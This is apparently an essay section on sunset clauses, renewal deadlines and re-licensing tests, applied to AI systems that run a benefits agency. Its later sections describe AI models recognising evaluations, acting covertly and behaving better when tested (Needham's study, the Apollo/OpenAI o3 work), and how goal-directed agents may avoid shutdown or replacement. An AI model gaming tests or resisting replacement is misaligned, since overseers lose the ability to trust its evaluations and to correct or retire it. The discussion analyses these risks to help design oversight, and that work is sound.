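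Enthusiasm for sunset laws faded quickly, and by around 1990 roughly a dozen states had repealed or suspended theirs. Reviews took a great deal of legislators' time and ended few agencies. Many of the early reviews covered small licensing boards, whose members lobbied hard to keep the boards while almost nobody else paid attention. Jefferson expected this kind of obstruction to block repeal, but in these states it helped incumbents win renewal.

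Texas passed its sunset law in 1977 and still has it. A commission of ten legislators and two members of the public reviews about 130 agencies, usually once every twelve years. Its staff examine each agency and publish a report, the commission holds hearings, and the agency lapses unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it. By 2023 the process had abolished 95 agencies, 42 outright (less than one a year) and 53 by merging them into others. The mergers are weak evidence that mistakes ended, since a merged agency can bring its staff, manuals and habits with it.

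Texas's sunset reviews probably have more effect by changing agencies than by abolishing them. The bill that continues an agency usually also amends its powers, and the legislature adopts most of what the commission recommends. The commission estimates that its reviews since the early 1980s have saved or raised about $1 billion, at a cost of tens of millions. But it is judging its own work, and the cost figure leaves out the time that agency staff and legislators spend on each review. Nobody knows how many of the changes Texas would have made without the reviews.

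Texas also shows how a politician can use an expiry deadline as leverage in an unrelated dispute. In 2017 the Texas Medical Board, which licenses doctors, was due to expire along with several boards that license therapists and social workers, though hardly anyone wanted them to disappear. Dan Patrick, who led the state senate, refused to pass the bill extending them unless the House accepted his proposals on property taxes and on which bathrooms transgender people may use. The session ended without an extension, and the governor had to call a special session, in which legislators extended the boards and the bathroom proposal failed.

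Texas has one safeguard that Madison might have liked, which gives a lapsed agency up to a year to close its affairs so that its work doesn't stop abruptly.

### Renewal against the clock

The US Congress has fought over expiring surveillance powers for almost two decades. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to require American companies to hand over the communications of foreigners abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies also collect the messages of Americans who write to those foreigners, and the FBI can search the collection for those Americans' communications. Congress created the power in 2008 with an automatic repeal date and has moved that date several times, including in a defence spending law (Congressional Research Service, 2024).

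In 2026 Congress repeatedly ran out of time to agree on renewing a surveillance power under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which was due to expire on 20 April. Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Extends Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act Deadline* (2026) reports that Congress passed a ten-day extension after an overnight attempt at a five-year renewal failed. On 29 April the House voted 235–191 for a renewal until 2029, but members had attached an unrelated ban on a government digital currency, and the Senate would not accept it. With hours left, both chambers agreed to another 45 days, according to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026).

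Then President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official, to oversee the intelligence agencies, and Democrats turned against any extension, according to CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026). On 11 June the House rejected a short extension by 198 votes to 218, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. Section 702 lapsed the next day. Much of the earlier debate was about whether agents should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages, but the final vote depended largely on who would run the agencies.

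Yet the surveillance did not stop. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that a transition clause in the 2008 act keeps every existing order and directive in force until its own expiry date. A special court approves the programme for up to a year at a time, and had reportedly done so in March. Companies must still comply, and they remain protected against lawsuits. A similar question came up in 2008, when an earlier surveillance law expired and Yahoo refused a directive issued under it. The court ordered Yahoo to comply.

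Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that the agencies can go on collecting until 17 March 2027. According to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, the intelligence director, Jay Clayton, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began to refuse.

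Demand Progress' *The April 20 FISA deadline is Fake* (2026), a campaign group's memo to congressional staff, argued that leaders were using the threat of an intelligence blackout to push through a renewal without reforms. The group has a side in the dispute, but events have supported it on this point. Members who want changes can hold out more easily when a lapse does little immediate harm. If a lapse would be a disaster, fear of it gives the advantage to whoever wants a renewal with no changes.

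The drawback is delay. By 4 December, almost six months after the lapse, Congress still had not settled the matter, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. Reform groups objected that members would have to accept the renewal or vote against the defence bill, with no separate vote on whether to require a warrant.

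Legislators also lacked important evidence. When the court approved the programme in March, it reportedly found that some search tools let analysts reach Americans' messages without the approvals and records that the law requires. The government had until 13 September to publish the ruling or a summary of it. According to IBTimes UK, two senators complained in late October that the ruling was still secret. A renewal date is supposed to make legislators examine how a power works, but the government withheld one of the most useful documents while they were deciding.

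In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argues that temporary laws are a legitimate tool but not a cure-all. Supporters of a permanent law face one large political fight, whereas supporters of a temporary law face several smaller ones, and the agency that carries it out has to keep returning to the legislature. The legislature can learn between votes, which Gersen thinks is especially valuable when it is responding to a newly recognised risk it knows little about. Critics such as the tax scholar Rebecca Kysar reply that repeated deadlines let politicians extract support from the same interest groups again and again.

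Gersen's case for temporary laws applies well to AI-run institutions, since nobody has long experience of them yet. But the advantage depends on lawmakers learning something between renewals. If Congress extended a mandate by ten days and then by 45, it would face two more renewal crises with almost no new evidence.

### Temporary institutions and binding agreements

William MacAskill, a philosopher at Forethought, thinks that if governments set up a joint project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), its governance should be explicitly temporary, with a clause requiring reauthorisation after a set period. Such a project could acquire enormous power, and its founders would know very little about the world it creates. His draft design in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* avoids locking in major decisions where possible.

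His precedent is Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global communications satellite network. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, describes its history. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements that gave the United States 60.1% of the votes and put an American company in charge of the system. In return for these generous terms and a quick start, the United States promised to negotiate permanent agreements later, and expected to do worse in them. Talks began in 1969, and the permanent agreements took effect in 1973, capping the American vote at 40% and requiring the company to hand over management.

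This is an encouraging case of a dominant country giving up control on schedule. However, the interim agreements stayed in force after 1969, and the network ran on the old terms through four years of negotiation. The default was continuation with a duty to renegotiate, which is much closer to what Jefferson proposed in 1816 than to what he proposed in 1789. The United States also had reasons to keep its word. It wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and a global network needed ground stations on other countries' territory. A country that led the world in superintelligence might no longer need its partners for anything by the time talks began.

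In Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Fin Moorhouse argues, to the contrary, that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will come out ahead, just as a homeowner can insure against lightning only before it strikes.

His main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each thinks it has an even chance of gaining a decisive advantage over the other, and that the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Suppose also that both value each tenfold increase equally, so that going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 10,000. Each side would then value the gamble the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would guarantee each of them 5,000.

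The chance to agree disappears as the countries become more certain who will win. A country that is 95% sure of winning values the gamble at 10,000 to the power 0.95, or about 6,300 units, so it would turn down an equal split of 5,000. On Moorhouse's assumptions, both sides would accept an equal split only while each side's chance of winning is between about 8% and 92%.

A sunset clause would defeat the purpose of such a deal. If the deal expired ten years after the race ended, the winner could wait it out. Moorhouse mentions expiry dates as one way to make a deal more modest and so easier to enforce, which trades some protection for a better chance that both sides comply. He recognises that enforcement is the weakest part of the proposal. A reader who commented on his shorter summary, Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, pointed out that powerful parties have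 often broken promises made when they were weaker.

The two proposals conflict less than they appear to. MacAskill wants to reopen the question of who governs an institution, while Moorhouse wants to settle in advance how the parties divide what they gain. Intelsat did some of both. Its interim agreements left votes and management open to renegotiation, but required any later agreement to protect members' investments and keep the system open to all member states of the UN's telecommunications agency. That seems like the right pattern for a large AI institution, with a few permanent guarantees and everything else set to expire on a schedule.

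Mistakes in the guarantees would then be the hardest to undo. Moorhouse suggests requiring the parties to show they understand the terms, capping the share of future resources anyone can stake, and voiding deals that were clearly misconceived when made. I would keep the list of permanent guarantees very short, because each one relies on the judgment of people who know less than their successors will.

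### The day the benefits agency's mandate lapses

Suppose the legislature gives the benefits agency a five-year mandate and fails to renew it in time. If the agency stops work, about 2,700 people a day apply and get no decision. After a month, roughly 83,000 claims are waiting. Fifty caseworkers, each deciding 2,000 claims a year, would need ten months to clear them, even if they handled no new ones.

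Legislators should expect a mandate to lapse at some point because its renewal missed the deadline. If each renewal has a 10% chance of missing its deadline, an agency with five-year mandates has a 65% chance of at least one lapse in fifty years. With two-year mandates, the chance is 93%. If a lapse would leave families without rent money, the legislature would probably renew any mandate, even one for a system that misreads seasonal wages. The agency therefore needs to make a lapse tolerable for claimants, because otherwise the legislature cannot credibly threaten one.

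The most important step is to keep the right to a benefit out of the mandate. A separate statute with no expiry date should define who qualifies, and the mandate should cover only how the agency decides claims and what its AI agents may do. This separation largely addresses Madison's fear that rights would vanish along with the laws supporting them. The legislature could then write the following defaults into the mandate.

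| Matter | What happens on the day of the lapse |
|---|---|
| The legal right to the benefit | It continues, because a separate statute grants it |
| Payments already awarded | They continue until each claimant's next scheduled review |
| New claims | For up to twelve months, AI agents may approve claims but only caseworkers may refuse them |
| Appeals | They continue, and the appeals office has permanent authority of its own |
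| The agents' power to refuse claims or revise their own guidance | It ends that day |

The rule on new claims deliberately favours claimants, because a wrong refusal can make someone lose their home, while a wrong approval wastes public money. The agents' 10,000 yearly mistakes about seasonal workers are all refusals, so caseworkers would now see each one before it took effect. They might still agree with the agents if they learned the rule on seasonal workers from the same badly written guidance.

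It would also be expensive. If the agents would refuse three claims in ten, caseworkers would have to review 300,000 cases a year, which takes 150 people. The agency cannot hire and train them in a week, so the legislature would have to fund a reserve in advance or arrange to borrow staff from neighbouring agencies. If a caseworker cannot reach a claim within, say, thirty days, the agency could pay the claimant provisionally and promise not to reclaim the money unless there was fraud. Some people who do not qualify would get money, and the legislature should decide beforehand how much of that it will accept.

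The twelve-month limit keeps the wind-down from becoming a second mandate. When it ends, the agents stop deciding claims and people take over, which would require about 500 staff at full volume. That is a serious threat, but legislators would have a year to avoid it by renewing the mandate, amending it or hiring staff. They could also pass another extension at the last minute, since a legislature can always change its own laws. The supplier's contract should require it to keep the system running through the wind-down at the old price. Otherwise, the supplier could demand a better deal by threatening to leave.

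The legislature can make a lapse less likely by setting the expiry date in the middle of a session, well away from elections and budget deadlines. At least six months before that date, the agency should have to publish its error rates and the appeals office its reversals. If the agency misses this deadline, the mandate should be eligible only for a single short extension, not a full renewal. Legislators should vote on the renewal as its own bill, with separate votes on disputed rules such as the treatment of seasonal wages. Otherwise they can only accept or reject the whole mandate, like Michigan's voters with their constitution.

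## Testing for renewal

Renewal can depend on an examination instead of a vote. Such re-licensing falls between forced exit and open-ended tenure, because a good incumbent can stay as long as it keeps passing. It works only if the examination can distinguish good incumbents from bad ones.

Whoever designs the examination has to decide who tests, who bears the burden of proof, what the test covers and what happens to a holder that fails. Shifting the burden of proof can reverse the result. Suppose the benefits agency's system may stay if it decides fewer than 1% of claims wrongly, and an examiner finds two errors in a sample of 300. The true error rate could plausibly be between about 0.1% and 2.4%. The system therefore stays if the examiner has to prove that it misses the standard, but if the supplier has to prove that it meets the standard, the system goes or the supplier pays for a larger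 sample. With no errors, 300 claims would be just enough to show a rate below 1% with 95% confidence.

The examiner should set a pass mark for each kind of claimant as well as for the overall score, because a high overall score can hide poor results for a small group. Suppose seasonal workers file 3% of all claims. An exam of 2,000 random claims would include about 60 of theirs. If the system wrongly refused 20 of those and made no other errors, it would score 99% overall and be renewed on that basis, despite scoring only 67% on seasonal workers' claims.

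### Reactors, pesticides and doctors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses a commercial reactor for up to 40 years and can then renew the licence for 20 years at a time. The NRC's *Reactor License Renewal* explains that economic and antitrust considerations determined the 40-year limit, not the limits of the technology, and that only the owner can decide to seek renewal. The owner must describe and justify how it will manage the effects of ageing on each structure and component under review, according to the NRC's *Reactor License Renewal & Subsequent Renewal*.

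By January 2022 the NRC had renewed the licences of 94 reactors, and it appears never to have refused a renewal outright. Nine of those reactors had already closed, eight of them during the extra years. Some owners withdrew their applications before the NRC decided. The owner of Crystal River 3 in Florida did so on 6 February 2013 and closed the plant two weeks later, according to the NRC's *Status of Initial License Renewal Applications and Industry Initiatives*.

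In the 1990s the European Union began to review about 1,000 active substances in pesticides already on sale, and manufacturers had to submit a dossier of studies showing that each could be used safely. When the review ended in 2009, about 250 substances had passed and only about 70 had failed the safety assessment. The other two thirds were taken off the market because manufacturers submitted no dossier, submitted an incomplete one, or withdrew it. Under the present rules, a first approval normally lasts up to ten years and a renewal up to fifteen.

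The American Board of Internal Medicine, a private body, used to certify specialists for life, but certificates issued since 1990 have lasted ten years. In most years, between about 10% and 20% of internists have failed the renewal exam on their first attempt, but well over 90% have eventually passed.

| | Length of a renewal | What the holder must do | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactors | 20 years | Justify a plan for managing ageing | 94 renewed by January 2022, apparently none refused |
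| EU pesticides already on sale | Up to 15 years | Submit studies showing safe use | About 26% passed, 7% failed, 67% dropped out |
| US internists | 10 years | Pass an exam on medical knowledge | Roughly 10% to 20% failed at first, few in the end |

A low refusal rate does not prove that a test is lax. Owners who expect to fail may never apply, and others fix problems before the test. The pesticide review removed far more substances through the burden of proof than through the assessment. That is efficient if the products that drop out are bad. But manufacturers also abandon harmless substances that sell too little to pay for the studies, so the 67% that dropped out must include some sound products. An AI rule that required an expensive dossier would likewise favour large suppliers over small ones, whatever the quality of their systems.

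A high failure rate also doesn't prove that a test does any good. The change in the internists' certificates created a natural experiment, since doctors certified in 1989 never had to recertify and those certified in 1991 did. In 2014 Bradley Gray and colleagues, several of whom worked for the board, compared the two groups' elderly patients. They found no difference in hospital admissions that good outpatient care should prevent, though the cost of care grew about 2.5% less for patients whose doctors had to recertify. A knowledge exam may measure something too far removed from what goes wrong in a clinic.

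### How renewal becomes a formality

The most innocent cause is efficiency. In December 2023 the NRC's commissioners told staff to return to completing renewal reviews in 18 months. According to the NRC's *License Renewal Progress*, the staff responded by matching the depth of each review to its risks and drawing on earlier reviews, and by August 2025 they were using artificial intelligence to streamline the safety evaluation. In April 2026 the NRC (2026) announced the fastest renewal in its history, which was the second for the Robinson plant in South Carolina. Both reactors at the Hatch plant in Georgia followed in June, Levin (2026) reports in *One More U.S. Nuclear License Renewed Another 20 Years*.

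Reviewers can reasonably use what earlier reviews learned, but a second review that starts from the first one's findings will tend to miss whatever the first one missed. Examiners, like AI systems, can therefore inherit flaws from their predecessors. The problem is worse if an AI examiner shares its training with the AI system it examines.

The standard can also become outdated while the reviews continue. NRC regulations set a goal of reviewing the agency's environmental findings every ten years. In 2013 the GAO, the auditing arm of Congress, found that the NRC had updated its safety guidance twice but had not revised most of its environmental rules and guidance since first issuing them in 1996.

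Delays in deciding on a renewal usually help the holder. A reactor whose owner applies at least five years before the licence expires can keep running until the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides. The owner of Diablo Canyon in California withdrew its application in 2018, changed its mind in 2022 when it was too late to meet the five-year deadline, and received an exemption. The EU similarly extends a pesticide's approval if the review is late through no fault of the applicant. The weedkiller glyphosate got an extra year this way in 2022, and in 2023 the European Commission renewed it for ten years after member states failed to reach the majority needed to approve or reject the renewal.

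Outsiders sometimes notice what the examiner overlooked. Opponents of the Turkey Point and Peach Bottom nuclear plants challenged renewals that would have let the reactors run into the 2050s. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *NRC revises previously issued subsequent license renewal for existing nuclear power plants*, the commissioners left the renewals in place but cut their end dates back to the early 2030s because of a flaw in the wording of the environmental statement. They made no finding that the reactors were unsafe. The case is a reason for the benefits agency to let claimants' organisations see the test and dispute a renewal.

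When an examiner passes every applicant, outsiders cannot tell whether all the applicants were sound or the examiner did not look. The agency could test this with AI systems in a way it cannot with reactors. It could copy its system, train or instruct some copies to make known mistakes, and submit them to the examiner unannounced. If the examiner caught 12 of 20 such copies, its true catch rate would probably lie between about 36% and 81%. That range is wide, but no such estimate exists for reactor renewals.

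### A test of 1,000 systems

Suppose a regulator has licensed 1,000 AI systems, of which 50 are faulty. Its renewal test catches 60% of the faulty ones and wrongly fails 10% of the sound ones. The regulator therefore removes 30 faulty systems and 95 sound ones. Of the 875 it renews, 20 are faulty, which lowers the share of faulty systems from 5% to 2.3%.

Those are decent results, but 95 of the 125 systems that failed had nothing wrong with them. If failure means immediate removal, three quarters of the disruption is wasted, and the regulator will soon be under pressure to make the test easier. It would do better to give the systems that fail a slower second test. Suppose this test catches 90% of the faulty systems and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones. It would then remove 27 faulty systems and about five sound ones from the 125. The renewed group would be 2.4% faulty, slightly worse than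 with immediate removal, but 90 more sound systems would stay in service.

All this assumes that the faults are separate, so that the test's misses are spread among them. That is roughly true of human practitioners but often not of AI systems, because hundreds of them may run on the same model. Suppose all 50 faulty systems share one fault, and the test has no question about it. The test then removes 95 sound systems and no faulty ones, so 50 of the 905 renewed systems are faulty, or 5.5%, up from 5% before the test.

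| | Faulty systems removed | Sound systems removed | Faulty share of those renewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate faults, one test | 30 | 95 | 20 of 875 (2.3%) |
| Separate faults, second test for those that fail | 27 | about 5 | 23 of 968 (2.4%) |
| One shared fault that the test misses | 0 | 95 | 50 of 905 (5.5%) |

If the faulty systems have separate faults and each miss is a matter of luck, a second round of testing a few years later would cut the faulty share to 1.0%. If they have the same fault, the share would rise to 6.1%, because each round removes more sound systems but none of the faulty ones.

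A regulator that measured its test on separate faults would report a 60% catch rate whether the systems had separate faults or shared one. If there is a 60% chance that the test contains a question about the shared fault, the expected number caught is still 30, but the test will catch either all 50 or none. To reduce the risk of missing all 50, the regulator could have several examiners write their questions independently, and cap the share of the market renewed on any one model. The cap would be unfair to whichever company makes the best model, but it is probably justified in services that people cannot do without.

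### Renewal when something changes

A test held every four years misses whatever happens in between. The alternative is to require a new test when something relevant changes. Aviation has a detailed version of this approach in DO-330, a standard for the software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft software. A tool that checks code in place of a person, for example, needs its own approval, called qualification, because a mistake in the tool could hide a mistake in the aircraft.

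*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) sets out when a tool must qualify again. If the tool, its documents and its working environment are unchanged, the old qualification stands. If only the environment has changed, the qualification stands provided the applicant shows that the new environment is equivalent. If the tool itself has changed, it must qualify again, though an analysis of the change may show that some of the earlier evidence still holds. What counts is whether a change affects the connection between the tool's output and the safety objective that the output is supposed to support, regardless of the size of the change.

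By default, a changed tool loses its approval, and the applicant has to argue for keeping it. Zietsman wants the written instructions that govern AI systems to include "epoch limits", which are conditions that end a document's validity. A limit could be a date, an event or a failed assumption. The last kind covers cases where no single event has occurred but the facts the author took for granted no longer hold.

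Zietsman had five AI raters score 34 sets of instructions for AI systems, and every set scored zero for stating when it would need review. The sample is small, and Zietsman designed the scoring scheme, as the paper acknowledges. But raters can easily tell whether a document contains an expiry condition, so the finding is probably right for these 34.

Zietsman also points out that aviation's methods assume that software gives the same output for the same input and that engineers can trace each behaviour back to a requirement, and neither holds for a large AI model. Zietsman therefore applies the aviation approach only to the governing document, which stays unchanged long enough to be examined. Passing such a review would show that the agency's mandate is complete and current, but not that the agents follow it.

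For the benefits agency, sensible triggers for a new exam would include an amendment to the rules on earnings, a new version of the supplier's model, a new claim form and a jump in the share of refusals that the appeals office reverses. The legislature might amend the definition of seasonal work a month after the system passes its exam, and a four-year certificate alone would let the system keep applying the old definition for most of that time. Event triggers can still miss problems. Nobody reported an event when the agents first misread the rule on summer wages, and the supplier has good reason to describe a large change as a small one or to deliver it in twelve monthly pieces. The agency should therefore compare each version with the one that last passed the exam, not with last month's, and also keep a fixed date for retesting.

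Proposals to give machine-learning models expiry dates are older than the current wave of AI agents. A VentureBeat article from about 2022 described an idea, inspired by food labels, in which a model past its date would stop making predictions, alert its developer or start retraining. The idea was a response to drift, where a model's data grows out of date. The property company Zillow, for example, had overestimated the value of houses it bought in 2021 by around $500 million.

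Andre Fu, then a student researcher at the University of Toronto, asked who would choose the expiry date and on what grounds. He also pointed out that a user could remove the expiry mechanism from a model's file. Bhuwan Dhingra of Duke University preferred to use the model's own confidence to judge when it was out of date. This would help with questions the model recognizes as unfamiliar, but not with the seasonal wages rule, which the agents misread with full confidence.

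### What the law requires now

The EU's AI Act contains something like a licence term. Under Article 44, a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products, lasts at most five years for AI in products such as machinery and four years for the uses listed in Annex III, such as biometric identification and hiring. The provider can have it extended repeatedly, each time for up to the same period and after a reassessment. A package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The law firm Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks the amendments in the text of the act, shows no change to these limits.

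Most of the systems in Annex III will never have such a certificate. For every category except biometrics, Article 43 requires providers to assess their own systems, without a notified body. Those categories include deciding who qualifies for public benefits, so if the benefits agency were in the EU, its supplier would assess its own system and no certificate would expire. Even for biometrics, a provider that has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards can choose self-assessment. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to the other categories, and the act requires it to consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

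The act also requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if the system stays with the same user. This rule covers self-assessed systems too. Changes to a system that continues to learn do not count if the provider described them in advance. That is reasonable for small, predictable adjustments, but a broad description could exempt many changes. None of these duties applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

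Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits are annual and apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later.

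The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. An auditor examines the developer and reports whether it has substantially complied with the law and how good its internal controls are. The developer picks and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days.

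A company can keep its models on the market after a bad report, and even if it skips the audit or breaks its own framework, though those violations carry a civil penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for each later one. The act's closest equivalent to a licence is a disclosure statement, which a large developer must have on file from 2027 to operate in the state, and must renew every year. The statement lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so renewing it involves no test. A version of the bill from before its final passage set the penalty for operating without a statement at $1,000 a day, which over a year would be less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered.

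Other legislators are still arguing about how to set up such audits. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that at a panel in December 2026, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia raised the conflict of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, raised an arguably more basic issue: he wanted lawmakers to define what an audit measures and against which standard. Illinois partly avoids this issue by auditing each company against a framework that the company wrote, which makes a vague framework easier to pass than a precise one.

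Congress could still change which audits states may require. A House bill introduced in July 2026 would have barred states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), one of the bill's sponsors outlined a revision on 19 November that would let stronger state laws survive. At the federal level, the leading companies have so far made only a voluntary pledge to use external auditors, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*.

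### Systems that recognise a test

Some machines, unlike a reactor, behave better when they are being inspected. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and clean their exhaust only during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Engineers had to program that behaviour deliberately, but an AI model might learn to behave differently during tests without anyone intending it.

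Language models can often tell when they are looking at a test. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts and asked which came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 92% for the human comparison group. Models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chats. Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones are probably better at it.

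Recognising a test matters only if it changes how the system behaves, and a second experiment from 2025 suggests that it sometimes does. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train the o3 model against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also wrote more often in its reasoning that it was probably being tested. When the researchers altered that reasoning, covert actions were more frequent if it no longer referred to a test. Part of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the model thought it was being tested.

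In the example of 1,000 systems, suppose that a faulty system acts soundly whenever it recognises the test. If it recognises the test half the time, the catch rate falls from 60% to 30%, and 3.9% of the renewed systems are faulty. If it recognises the test nine times in ten, the catch rate falls to 6%. The test then removes three faulty systems and 95 sound ones, which raises the faulty share from 5% to 5.2%. A renewal test raises the faulty share whenever it removes a smaller proportion of the faulty systems than of the sound ones.

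The obvious remedy is to hide the test in ordinary work. This is fairly easy for the benefits agency, because one claim looks much like another. Staff could feed 2,000 test claims into the normal queue over several months and intercept the decisions before they reach anyone. They would need to use claims that caseworkers had decided and the agents had never seen, or an agent could look up the earlier answer in the case memory. The agency could then compare the results with those of the announced exam. If the system made 5 errors in 2,000 claims in the exam and 20 in the queue, the difference would probably not be due to chance, and the agency would have reason to refuse renewal even if the system passed both tests.

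Hidden tests are much harder to write for rare and serious misconduct. To find out whether a system would sabotage its overseers, an examiner has to invent an opportunity for sabotage, and invented opportunities tend to look artificial. Watching the system's real work avoids that problem but may take years to produce one informative case. A passed test is therefore weak evidence about this kind of misconduct, and a regulator should not accept it as grounds for a long renewal.

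## Treating the outgoing system: incentives and obligations

A system that fails its renewal exam or reaches the end of its last permitted term usually has to keep working until its successor is ready. During that time, the agency still depends on the system even though its supplier has lost the contract. Politicians under term limits spend their whole final term in this position, so there is good evidence about how people behave once they know when they will leave.

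### The last term

Elections give incumbents who can run again a reason to work hard, and they let voters remove incompetent ones. A term limit takes away that reason in the final term. But politicians who reach a final term have usually survived an election already, so they tend to be more able than newcomers. Comparing final terms with earlier ones therefore mixes the effect of lost incentives with that of greater ability.

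*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections* (Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, 2011) separates the effect of effort from that of ability and experience by comparing American governors under different term limits. Over about half a century, nearly a third of the states went from allowing governors one term to allowing two, while other states had a two-term limit or none. Two governors in the same term have won the same number of elections, so if only one can run again, a difference in their results should reflect effort. Two governors who cannot run again have the same incentive to reduce their effort, so if one is in a first term and the other in a second, a difference in their results should reflect ability and experience.

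Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again than under governors in the same term who could not. Re-elected governors also did better on these measures than first-term governors with the same eligibility. The two effects were similar in size. Voters who want more public services may not see lower spending as better performance, but that objection applies less to growth and borrowing costs.

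An example based on their model shows how the effects combine. Suppose that half of all candidates are competent. Competent governors always succeed if they work hard and succeed 60% of the time if they don't, while the others never succeed. Under a one-term limit, nobody has a reason to work hard, so governors succeed 30% of the time. Under a two-term limit, competent governors work hard in their first term to win a second, so first-term governors succeed 50% of the time. Voters re-elect only the successful ones, so every second-term governor is competent and succeeds 60% of the time without working hard.

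In this example, the last term looks better than the one before it, although effort has collapsed. Alt and colleagues think something similar explains a puzzle about governors. The economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case found that term-limited governors taxed and spent more than others between 1950 and 1986, but the difference faded when they added later years. In the later years, more of the term-limited governors were in a second term, so voters had already judged their performance and reelected them.

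Fouirnaies and Hall see a weakness in the study of governors. Better people may run when they can hope for two terms instead of one, and the comparison would then overstate the effect of effort. They avoided this problem by measuring how each state legislator's behaviour changed in the last permitted term, relative to the change among colleagues over the same period. Their data cover 14 states with limits of three terms or more, about 6,200 legislators, more than 780,000 bills and over 16 million votes.

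In their last term, legislators sponsored fewer bills, did less committee work and missed more votes. Party leaders may have caused some of this, since they may prefer to give committee seats to members who will face voters again. Fouirnaies and Hall found no sign that departing legislators voted more extremely or more moderately.

Final terms may also benefit voters. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that politicians with less to gain from re-election act more on their own preferences, which reveals those preferences to voters. Voters can then remove the politicians they disagree with, so a two-term limit can leave them better off. This works only if an election is still to come, so it favours limits that allow re-election over single terms.

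The benefits agency should expect its supplier to slacken in the last term more than its model. Suppose that renewal would earn the supplier $3 million in profit, and that correcting the misreading of summer wages would cost $100,000 and raise the chance of renewal by ten percentage points. The correction is then worth $300,000 to the supplier, but only while renewal is possible. For the last term, the agency could hold back part of the fee until the appeals office has settled that term's appeals. If the correction also raises the supplier's chance of receiving this money by ten points, the agency would have to hold back more than $1 million to make the correction worthwhile for the supplier.

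Offering the model itself a bonus would probably do nothing. Kolt (2025) points out in *Governing AI Agents* that such rewards rely on self-interest, which AI agents lack by default, and that harm from an AI agent often comes from incompetence rather than disloyalty.

### Why an agent might avoid replacement

An agent that pursues a goal over time can have a reason to stay in place even if nobody gave it a wish to survive, since it will usually achieve less of that goal if someone removes it. Theorists call this instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would all find it useful to keep running.

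Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) showed in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that an agent's reason to avoid its own end can disappear or even reverse. An idealised agent that chooses whatever brings the most future reward treats its end as a state that gives zero reward forever, so it avoids that state if its rewards are positive and seeks it if they are negative.

Suppose a benefits agent earns 1 point for each correct decision and 0 for each wrong one. Shutdown earns nothing, so the agent has a reason to avoid it. If the designer subtracts 1 point from the score for each decision, a correct decision earns 0 and a wrong one loses 1. The agent has the same reason as before to decide each claim correctly, but because it will sometimes make mistakes, it can expect a negative total if it carries on, and it would rather stop. A designer who changed the scoring for convenience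 could reverse the agent's attitude to retirement without noticing. The proofs of this result concern an ideal agent that no computer can run, and today's language models do not simply add up points, so the result is more a warning about design than a prediction.

How much a goal-directed agent loses by being replaced also depends on what happens to it afterwards. Suppose an agent expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it stays, and only 20 if a successor with different goals replaces it. If the operator deletes the agent, it loses 80 units. If the operator stores it instead, and there is a 25% chance that someone will restart it in the same role, it can expect to achieve 40 units, so its expected loss falls to 60.

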